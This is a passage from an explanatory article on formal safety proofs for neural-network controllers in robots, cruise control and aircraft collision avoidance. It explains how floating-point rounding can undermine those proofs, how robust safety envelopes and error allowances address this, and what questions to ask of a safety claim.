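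For one of the two safe networks, approximate bounds produced false alarms, and ruling them out required exact calculations. Both networks are tiny by the standards of modern AI, but earlier proofs of safety at all future times in similar settings covered networks of at most 30 units. Other verifiers follow the set of reachable states forward in time. Their approximation errors accumulate, so their guarantees usually cover seconds rather than hours.

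### When rounding breaks the proof

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the doubling system, full correction keeps a state of exactly 1 at 1 forever. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the next number above 1 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ higher. If rounding moves the state there, the system fails at step 56 even under perfect control. At 50 steps per second, that takes just over a second.

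Slowing down earlier doesn't always prevent a collision. Under the envelope, the robot can move towards the wall or stop, but it can't reverse. If rounding adds a forward speed of one millionth of a metre per second, a robot that stops 1 metre from the wall will hit it after 11.6 days, and one that stops further away will hit it later.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert therefore check the envelope before they check the network. They model this check as a game in which the controller picks an allowed action and an opponent then changes it by up to a fixed amount. The envelope is robust if the controller can always pick an action that the opponent cannot make unsafe. The forward-only envelope fails this test if the opponent can change the action at all, but an envelope that lets the robot reverse can pass.

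The controller also has to use this freedom. Lowering the robot's speed by 0.5 everywhere makes it back away when it is very close to the wall. The next distance becomes p²/(p + 10) + 0.5, which leaves room for errors. The researchers proved that the robot then stays safe even if its distance reading and its speed are each wrong by up to 0.25.

When a proof allows for a known amount of error, the program can also use fewer bits and run faster. For the robot, standard 32-bit code had a worst-case rounding error of about 0.000005, far below the allowance of 0.25. An automatic tool produced code that stayed within the allowance, used at most 17 bits per number, and ran in 30 machine cycles instead of 68. However, fewer bits are not always enough. For one cruise controller, *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) gives a worst-case rounding error of 0.146 in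 16-bit arithmetic and 0.0000174 in 32-bit arithmetic.

An existing proof can have no allowance for error. Under the earlier envelope for cruise control, a state was safe if full braking could still prevent a crash, which assumes that the car brakes at exactly full strength. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert found that this envelope was not robust, revised it and proved the new version safe. They then verified a network with 256 ReLU units under the revised rules. Allowing for errors raised the verification time from 2 minutes to 9. They also verified the two safe aircraft networks again with an error allowance, which took 21% and 45% longer.

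When a network chooses from a short list of actions and two have almost equal scores, a tiny error can switch its choice from gentle acceleration to full braking, or the reverse. The proof must then show that both actions are safe in that state. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding in guarantees that, like the grid check, rely on a maximum rate of change.

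### Questions to put to a safety claim

A safety claim covers a particular set of states. The system must start in that set and never leave it, even when another controller takes over. The two safe aircraft networks do not make the collision-avoidance system safe, because a new instruction can switch control to one of the unsafe networks.

A safety proof covers only the disturbances its model allows. The cruise-control model of Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so their proof doesn't cover a driver in front who brakes. When they tried aircraft that were climbing or descending, they found unsafe cases even for the two networks they had proved safe in level flight.

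Anyone who claims that a policy is safe should specify the time horizon the claim covers. If the horizon is finite, the designer needs to know what state the system will be in at the end. If the claim includes a probability, they should specify whether it applies to a step, an episode or all future time, because small risks compound when repeated.

A theorem about exact values doesn't cover a trained network that approximates them, and a proof about the network in exact arithmetic doesn't cover code that rounds. Extending the guarantee to the running program requires bounding the errors added at each step and proving that the policy stays safe despite them. If the designer later retrains the network or switches to a lower-precision number format, the proof no longer applies without a new check.
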